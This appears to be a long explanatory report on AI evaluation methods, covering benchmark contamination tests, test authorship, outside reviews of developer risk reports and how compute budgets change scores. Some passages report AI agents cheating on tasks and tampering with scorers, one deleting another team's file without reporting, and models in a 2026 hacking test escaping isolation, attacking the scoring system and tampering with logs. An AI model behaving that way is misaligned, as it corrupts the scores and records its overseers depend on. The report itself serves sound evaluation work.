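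Hiring an outside evaluator to run a public benchmark doesn't remove any of these problems. The developer trained and tuned the system before the evaluator arrived, and the answers are still on the web. An outsider can cut off web access and remove answers from the test environment, but the developer can do the same, so the benefit of these precautions doesn't depend on the evaluator's independence.

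### A fresh test of the same kind

The most direct check is to write new questions that match the old ones in everything but age, and see whether the system scores lower on them. The evaluator needs good question writers and must run both sets in the same harness.

The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They built it to check GSM8k, a public collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. After a quality audit and some trimming to match the size of the answers in GSM8k, 1,205 problems remained.

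The team also checked that the two sets were alike. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's, did worse at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or no accuracy. Even the models that did worse had real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

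Strong models may have lost little because their developers kept the test out of the training data, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Top scores on GSM8k had already passed 95% by mid-2024, so the finding is weak evidence of how much today's models gain from exposure to harder tests.

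### Reading the gap

Suppose a model gets 90% on 1,000 public questions and 84% on 1,000 fresh ones. The standard error of the 6-point gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 points. The 95% range is therefore about 3 to 9 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the fresh questions may simply be harder.

To separate the two explanations, the evaluator needs a control model released before the public questions existed. It can't have seen either set, so any gap in its scores comes from difficulty. If the control gets 60% on the public set and 54% on the fresh one, difficulty could account for the newer model's whole 6-point drop. If the control gets 60% on both, contamination is the more likely explanation. But the control's gap of zero has sampling error too, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference between the two models' gaps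 is 6 points with a range of roughly 1 to 11. A precise estimate of the inflation requires more questions or several controls.

The control must also be able to solve a fair share of the questions. A model that fails nearly everything in both sets will show almost no gap, even if the new questions are much harder. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates the public test, and found almost no difference between their scores on the two sets. Both models were weak, so the comparison of human solve rates is probably better evidence that GSM1k was no harder.

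### Questions from before and after the cutoff

Some benchmarks regularly produce new questions. Because each question is dated, an evaluator can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how LiveCodeBench does this with programming problems. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) describes a way to build questions automatically, in two-month batches, from facts that have changed. A sudden drop in scores at the cutoff suggests contamination, but a slow decline across many batches may just mean that the questions are getting harder.

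Testing a model on questions written after its training cutoff takes little effort, but the evaluator usually has to rely on the developer for the cutoff date, and later rounds of training may include newer material. A new question can also closely resemble an old one. Several problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, were very similar to problems that were online before the contest. A model may also do badly on questions about recent events because it doesn't know the news. *AntiLeakBench* avoids this by giving the model a text to answer from.

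### Asking the model to finish a question

An evaluator can also give the model the first part of a test question and see whether it produces the rest. This requires only a way to enter raw text. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites a test of this kind on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. Given the first 60% of each question, the model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions.

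Anand then measured how often such tests go wrong, using seven models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME. Three of the models might have seen the 2025 problems, but none could have seen the 2026 ones. When the models received 80% of each problem, 8.6% of their completions were exact matches. The rate was 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone, where memory can't explain the matches. Many AIME problems end with a stock request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. When the models received 40% or 60% of the problem, there were no exact matches. Anand recommends giving at most 60% of a question and suggests leaving at least 15 words to complete.

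The method also misses cases. DeepSeek built two smaller models by further training Qwen2.5-Math models. These showed almost no recall of MATH-500, although earlier work had found heavy recall in Qwen2.5-Math. Further training may have erased the exact wording while leaving some of the benefit, though Anand does not claim to have proved this. Completing a long remainder exactly is therefore strong evidence that a model has seen a question, but failing to complete it is weak evidence that it hasn't.

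### The order test

A benchmark's owner usually posts it as a file with the questions in an arbitrary order. A model trained on the file may have learned that order and assign it a higher probability than other orders of the same questions, which there is no reason to expect from a model that has never seen the file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test based on this difference.

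The evaluator joins the questions into one long text in their published order and records the log probability that the model assigns to it, which measures how likely the model finds the text. The evaluator then shuffles the questions *m* times and records the figure for each shuffled text. If *k* of the shuffled texts are more probable than the published one,

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

If a model hasn't seen the file, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last, so *p* will fall below 0.05 no more than 5% of the time. Few detection methods guarantee such a limit on false alarms.

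With 99 shuffles, *p* can't go below 0.01, and reaching very small values this way takes an impractical number of runs. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block *i*, the evaluator computes

*s*ᵢ = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

and then uses a *t*-test to see whether the average *s*ᵢ is above zero. A slight preference for the published order in most of the blocks can then add up to strong evidence.

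To measure the test's sensitivity, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with benchmarks planted in its training data. When a benchmark appeared ten times, *p* was about 2 in 100 billion or smaller. When it appeared only once, the test missed it, with *p* between 0.16 and 0.48. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues then ran the test on four public models and eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, was borderline once they allowed for the number of tests.

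The evaluator needs log probabilities for whole texts, which a commercial service may not supply. The published order must also be arbitrary, because any model may assign a higher probability to questions that are in numbered order or sorted by topic. To check this, the team ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, and found that it did not assign a significantly higher probability to the published order. The test only detects a model that has learned the file in order, so it will miss one trained on paraphrases or on the same questions shuffled.

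### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In the simplest version, the evaluator measures how well the model predicts the text and counts the text as seen if the score passes a threshold. Plain or commonplace writing is easy to predict even if the model hasn't seen it, so some methods correct for this, for example by comparing the score with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. Many methods need the probabilities behind the model's output, while some need only the text it generates and others need far more access to the model.

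In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of these methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so they could check which texts the models had seen. They matched the seen and unseen texts closely for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality. The best methods reached an AUC of only 0.68. When the two groups of texts differed in style or date, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42.

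Such differences explain many of the better results in earlier work. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six datasets used to develop these methods and found that a simple classifier could tell seen texts from unseen ones by their words, without using the language model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that the task is hard because large models are often trained on a text only once, which leaves little trace, and because unseen texts share many phrases with seen ones. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that stronger methods beat chance, but they require training several comparison models, which few evaluators can afford.

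Many benchmarks come with practice questions that developers are allowed to train on and test questions that they are not, so someone checking a benchmark needs to know which of these a model has learned from. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested could determine this reliably.

A developer's statement that it "found no contamination" means little unless the developer also names the method and what it could have caught, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends. Overlap between the test and the training data doesn't prove that a score is too high. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) examined six benchmarks and found that 1% to 47% of the questions were contaminated, depending on the benchmark. Exposure raised accuracy markedly on two benchmarks and hardly at all on a third, the general-knowledge test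 MMLU. A fresh matched test is usually the best choice for a buyer because it measures the inflation directly.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI coding. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a bug report or change request from an open-source project, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an earlier set. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

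OpenAI tested whether models had memorized the tasks by having GPT-5 question three of them: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given each task and its correct fix, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could have only from training. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced a fix or the wording of a task in at least some cases. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix, including line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but not how often each model did this, so the exercise can't show how much memorization raised any score.

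The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the flawed tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because models were failing them. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

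The two faults make each other worse. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history. A skilled programmer without that knowledge would probably have failed. On tasks like this, prior exposure to the software matters more than skill. Near the top of the ranking, the order depends on a few tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that the differences between neighbouring agents in the top ten were smaller than the errors in the benchmark's tests.

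OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead because it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, but more had tests or instructions that would make a correct fix fail.

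Developers still quote scores that they know are doubtful. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 added a note to its SWE-Bench Pro score about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote to Claude Opus 4.7's coding scores. These notes are better than nothing, but they don't give a corrected score. Anyone relying on such a score should ask for a second one that excludes the suspect tasks.

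### Private sets, renewed tests and promises not to log

OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping the questions, the answers or both private. A private test set works well against copying, but Angulo and colleagues argue that it protects against only one of the five types of contamination they distinguish. It doesn't help, for example, if the source material is public or if the answer is somewhere in the test environment.

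A regularly renewed test relies on its questions being new rather than secret. The owner can publish old questions for outsiders to inspect, but somebody has to keep paying for new ones. Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable unless the owner reruns older models on the new questions.

Under a non-logging agreement, the developer promises not to store the evaluator's questions or train on them. The promise matters most for a private test set, which loses its value if the developer keeps a copy. Outsiders usually can't verify that the developer has kept the promise. When Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to commercial models, they relied on their belief that providers don't usually train on such material, and held back a few spare problems in case they were wrong. If the developer has released the model for download, the evaluator can run it on machines separate from the developer's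 and doesn't need the promise.

| Route | Private set | Regularly renewed test | Non-logging agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in training data, reworded or not | Closes it while the questions stay secret | Closes it for questions newer than the model, barring old twins | Protects a private set after its first use |
| Source material in training data | No effect | Closes it if the sources are new too | No effect |
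| Answers on the web during the test | Closes it unless a public source gives the answer | Works until someone posts the answers | No effect |
| Answers in the test environment | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Questions on the developer's servers | The risk remains | Limits the damage, because questions expire | Closes it if the developer complies |
| Repeated tuning | Helps if the developer sees few scores | Helps, because the questions change | No effect |

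To guard against a system finding answers in the test environment, the evaluator has to isolate the system and read the logs of each run. Angulo and colleagues stress that a benchmark's owner can't certify in advance that this won't happen, because it depends on what one model does in one run. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models in a test of hacking ability broke out of their enclosed environment and into other companies' systems. OpenAI at first said the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system. The investigators also found that the models' logs had been tampered with, so reading the logs would not have been enough.

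Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents outsiders from checking its questions. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks and their tests, and anyone else could have done the same. If a private benchmark has wrong answers or unfair tests, only its owner can notice. This is most troubling when the owner also developed the system being tested. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal coding benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted.

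A common compromise is to publish some of the questions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) released 24 of its 100 coding tasks, with their graders and results, and held out the other 76. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also has a held-out set. Published samples let outsiders judge a test's style and difficulty, but a small sample is a weak check for errors. If 10 of 100 tasks were faulty, a random sample of 24 would miss all of them about 6% of the time. A sample that the owner picked by hand would be an even weaker check.

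The owner can also let an outside reviewer inspect the whole set in confidence, or promise to publish it later. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open-source models reached 95% on it. With a fixed date, the questions can stay secret while they are useful, and outsiders know when they can check the results.

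## Who writes the tasks and the scoring rules

Private, newly written questions stop a system from answering from memory, but whoever writes them and decides what earns a mark can still change the result a good deal without changing the system. A developer that writes its own test therefore keeps much of its influence over the score, even if an outsider runs the test.

### How an author can change a score

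Whoever writes an evaluation first chooses its tasks, and that choice affects the score. Suppose a coding model solves 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. It will score 78% on a test with 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, but 42% on a test with 20 short tasks and 80 long ones. Both scores are accurate, and a developer could honestly call either test a test of coding. Reporting separate results for short and long tasks would remove the ambiguity, because those results don't depend on the mix.

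The comparison group affects how good a score looks. A score of 80% seems impressive if human experts get 50%, but poor if they get 95%. The evaluation's author decides who is in the comparison group, how long they have and what they may look up.

The definition of success also affects the score. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5% when every correct submission counted as a success, and 26.1% when passes that involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online, did not count. Stern warnings in the task wording cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although warnings made four of the models cheat more.

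Graders also make mistakes, whether they are people, programs or other language models. If *p* is the true share of right answers, *m* the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts,

observed score = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers (*m*) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (*f*), a model that is right 80% of the time scores 76%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 55%. The 30-point lead shrinks to 21 points. The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected correct fixes are an example of a high *m*. Errors do more harm when they affect some models more than others, for instance if a grader is more lenient towards answers in one developer's usual style.

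If the evaluation gives a pass-or-fail result, its author also sets the pass threshold. A model that solves 48 of 100 tasks fails at a threshold of 50% and passes at 45%, but with a standard error of 5 points, the test can't reliably show whether the model's true success rate is above or below either threshold. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the score can ensure that its system passes.

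### Checking the developer's test or writing another

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two ways outsiders can check a safety claim. In confirmation, they examine the developer's own test and the conclusions drawn from it. In what the Forum calls robustness assessment, they test the claim with different methods, which may include trying to defeat the system's safeguards.

| Type | What outsiders do | What they can catch | What they can miss |
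|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Rerun the developer's test | Faulty code, biased scoring, results that depend on small changes to a prompt | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Confirmation | Review the test's design | Tasks that don't match the claim, missing topics | Errors that appear only when the test runs |
| Confirmation | Review the argument from results to conclusion | Selective evidence, circular reasoning, overconfidence | Differences between the documents and the real system |
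| Robustness | Test the claim with their own tasks | Risks the developer didn't think to test | Whatever their own methods overlook |
| Robustness | Attack the safeguards | Protections that fail under pressure | Attacks that other people find after release |

The Forum gives the example of hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. A reviewer of the design can ask whether these exercises measure the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. Rerunning them won't settle this, because the score would be the same either way. Agreement between two differently designed tests is stronger evidence than a successful rerun, because different designs are less likely to share a mistake.

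The Forum also describes supplementation, where outside experts design tests for a developer's internal use. A biologist may improve a company's test this way, but the company still decides what to do with it, so supplementation is more a form of help for the developer than a check on it.

The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold. This saves money, but developers usually estimate a model's distance from the threshold using their own tests. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer may conclude that nobody needs to write a different test.

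Outside assessments often mix these approaches. METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task, during ten working days of access. A reader would want to know who picked the 212 benchmarks, because a long list can still leave out the ones that matter.

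A review can also consist only of reading the developer's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only the report can find weak arguments in it, but not failed experiments that the company left out.

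### Microsoft's test of medical diagnosis

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, the company's AI system for diagnosing patients. Microsoft built and ran the test. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering medical tests. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time.

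That gap depended heavily on the choice of cases. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Its lead fell from 47 points to 33, mainly because the physicians did better. The scores on typical cases are a better starting point for comparing the system with doctors on an ordinary shift.

Peer review gave experts outside Microsoft a chance to question the methods and ask for missing details before publication, a useful check that a company's announcement alone doesn't offer. But referees normally judge the study as submitted and don't choose the cases, recruit the physicians or run the system again. In the Forum's terms, peer review is a form of confirmation, mostly of the design and the argument.

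An outside author might have made several decisions differently.

- *The cases.* A hospital could have supplied a run of consecutive patients, including people with minor complaints or nothing wrong. Unpublished cases would also have reduced the risk that the system had read about them.
- *The comparison group.* A generalist who meets a baffling case would often call a specialist. An outsider might have tested specialists, or physicians using an AI system themselves.
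- *The definition of success.* Naming the disease is only part of a doctor's work. A hospital might take marks off for needless or risky tests, or for missing an emergency.

Not all of these changes would favour the physicians. Time pressure would probably hurt them more than the software. A lead of 33 points on typical cases is also too large for a slightly stricter marking scheme to erase. The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO solves simulated cases better than generalists do, but weaker evidence about patients who forget their symptoms or describe them badly, because Microsoft didn't test that.

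### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Its models already scored near the maximum on most of its tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

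METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey's key question, which was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR considered this a significant flaw.

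METR also criticised the framing, which it thought might push people towards lower answers. The survey opened with a statement that it would help to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the table with the crucial question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both the framing and the small sample minor issues. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all said no from the start, up to about 17% of similar staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

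Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing.

Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It told METR that the person with the missing answer "was clearly answering something different". METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. METR published a second version of its review without the complaint about the missing answer, because it expected Anthropic to correct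 the wording.

In May 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use in which no one reported the model automating a key field of research. An outsider who had only repeated Anthropic's survey would therefore have missed most of the evidence for the conclusion.

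The disagreement over the next report was about a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for concluding that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The company must observe or expect its models' abilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but wrote independently of it.

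Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

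That seems right. Lowering the baseline by 2% would turn 1.97 into 2.01, and nobody can measure the pace of research that finely. Anthropic's sentence was defensible as arithmetic, but it sounded more certain than the private version.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic that the danger was low for the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then, METR had examined a large amount of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic's position had also moved closer to METR's. Cotra notes that in a November securities filing, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold.

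In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's view of the risk but disputed how the company had measured or described it. A reader who checked only whether the two agreed on the risk would have missed these disputes, which were the more useful findings.

### When the developer supplies the questions

One organisation can write the tasks and another can run the evaluation. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards on malicious hacking queries that OpenAI had provided.

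A developer can have a good reason to supply the queries used to test what its model refuses. It decides what the model should refuse, and outsiders who have to guess may waste time on requests the developer allows. But whoever writes the list decides which dangers the evaluation covers. The developer may leave out a request because it never thought of it, or because it knows the model handles it badly.

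When a developer writes the queries used to test its own safeguards, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. The developer gains nothing by choosing queries that embarrass it, so its authorship is no reason to doubt a failure. A pass shows only that the safeguards held for the kinds of request the developer included. An evaluator can reduce this problem by adding its own queries and reporting the results for each set separately.

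### Authority over rules, content and infrastructure

Adan and colleagues name these divisions of work. Framework authority is the power to set an evaluation's rules, including what counts as harm, which metrics and automated scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. Content authority is the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within rules someone else has set. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access an evaluation needs. In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI had content authority over the queries it supplied.

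The team applied this scheme to twelve African evaluation projects dated between November 2022 and December 2025, and treated framework and content authority together as authority over design.

| Who led the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
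| Africans | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| Africans | Nobody, as no models were run | 2 | Limited to critique and analysis |
| Africans | Partly Africans | 1 | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | 2 | High |

The two projects with high independence were a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti, a South African project that used its universities' own hardware along with rented computing. No project achieved more than partial independence by controlling only the design. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few to support a statistical claim.

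In a fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, but no African institution designed the evaluation or did the analysis. Money doesn't fully explain this, since the whole study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor.

Authors who fully control a benchmark's design can still inherit someone else's assumptions. AfroBench, an African-led benchmark, covers 64 African languages but adapts many of its tasks from English datasets. A low score could mean that a model is weak in a language, or that the adapted task no longer tests the language properly.

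Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises that government AI institutes held between November 2024 and July 2025. In each, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the second, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for annotators, while Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, even the tasks that Kenya wrote were scored under the lead institutes' framework.

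In that third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could have spotted errors in Kiswahili better than most, but they did not control the scorer. The records are not enough to show that this division of work caused the errors. The division also doesn't simply separate rich countries from poor ones, since there is no record of Canada running models in any of the exercises either.

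A list of contributors shows little about who influenced a result. An institute that supplied 100 tasks may have had no say in how they were scored.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Outside authors can measure behaviour that developers have little reason to publicise. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results on 17 safety benchmarks. These cover misuse of chemistry and biology, as well as flattery, manipulative design and how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish every result.

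Cheating rates varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A developer whose model had a high cheating rate would be unlikely to include it in a launch announcement, but a buyer choosing an agent to work unsupervised would want to see it.

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so the choice of scenarios matters. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's whole rate could therefore come from about one scenario, which a different author might have left out. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate equals cheating every time in nearly 16 of the 25, so replacing any one scenario would not change its position much. Large gaps in the ranking are therefore more reliable than small ones.

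Gray Swan also defined cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Some authors would call that carelessness rather than cheating.

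Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to get models to break their rules. These draw on the ideas of far more people than one company's staff, but the organiser still has to choose how to count successes. In the November 2026 competition, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, and 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. A developer would prefer to quote the 2.8% figure, but the 26% figure gives a better idea of how many determined people will succeed.

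Gray Swan's own researchers chose the scenarios, and because the benchmark items are private, outsiders can't check whether they suit some models better than others. Gray Swan also markets evaluations to model developers, and in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* it offers them findings to cite when they release a model. The tracker's changelog for 2 December mentions a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark. If this means that Meta, which develops models, helped to create the benchmark, readers should know what it contributed. This doesn't show that the ranking is unfair, but Gray Swan could settle much of the doubt by saying which of the developers it ranks are customers and whether any of them saw or suggested scenarios.

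### Checks to make on the author

A reader can make some of these checks from a published report, and a commissioner can write the rest into the contract.

- Find out separately who set the rules, who wrote the tasks, who built the grader and who chose the threshold. "Developed with outside experts" may refer to only one of these.
- Ask for the date of the threshold and of the first results. If the threshold came second, ignore the verdict and look at the score.
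- Remove the most influential task, or count doubtful cases the other way, and see whether the conclusion changes.
- Check whether the test could have produced a result that its author would not like. A survey whose lowest option is "below 50%" can't show that a risk is very low, but it can easily look as if it does.
- Count the missing answers, and ask whether anyone changed an answer after a follow-up. A fair follow-up includes people who gave the convenient answer.
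- Look up who the human comparison group were, what they could use and whether people like them would normally do the job.
- If the developer supplied any tasks, ask for a separate score on the tasks it didn't supply.
- When an outsider "verified" a result, find out whether they reran the developer's test, read about it or wrote another. For a claim that matters a great deal, insist on at least one test that the developer did not design.

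## Who runs the test, and on what version

Two evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and still get very different scores. Whoever runs a test decides what tools the model gets, how long it may work, how many tries it has and how carefully anyone checks its successes. A developer can use these decisions to make its system look better. An outsider has less reason to do that but can easily choose badly.

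### One model, many scores

The token budget has a large and well-measured effect. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK study behind the 59% gain that OpenAI cites, covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the budget, so roughly

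score = *a* + *b* log₁₀(tokens).

Every tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount, *b*, so a doubling adds about 0.3*b*. The gain of up to 59% came from increasing tokens from 10 million to 100 million, which required no special technical skill from the operator. With a 59% gain, an agent that completes 10 of the 32 steps would complete about 16.

Larger token budgets also improve results on shorter tasks. In AISI's collection of narrower hacking tasks, models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some. On public software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, therefore recommends testing recent models with large budgets.

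Testing with a small token budget also understates how fast models improve, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI measured improvement by time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. The Decoder reports that the horizon on hacking tasks doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens per task, but every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. At the midpoints of those ranges, the horizon grows about fivefold in six months with the smaller budget and more than sixteenfold with the larger one. A government that watched only the test with the smaller budget would badly overestimate how long it had to prepare.

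The number of attempts can change a score just as much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had an even chance of success, one attempt per task would give a score of 50%. An evaluator who allowed five attempts and counted any success would report 66%, and one who required all five to succeed would report 34%.

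People often estimate the effect of repeated attempts with the formula

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

where *p* is the success rate and *k* the number of attempts. Applied to the overall rate of 50%, it gives 97% for five attempts instead of 66%. The formula works for a single task with independent attempts, but it fails for an average over tasks, because some tasks stay out of reach however often the agent tries.

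The figure that matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A criminal can usually tell at once whether an attack worked and can keep trying, so OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $20 and one in 50 succeeds, a success costs $1,000 on average, which may be cheap for the attacker. But a doctor who can't tell the right diagnosis from 49 wrong ones gains very little from the extra attempts.

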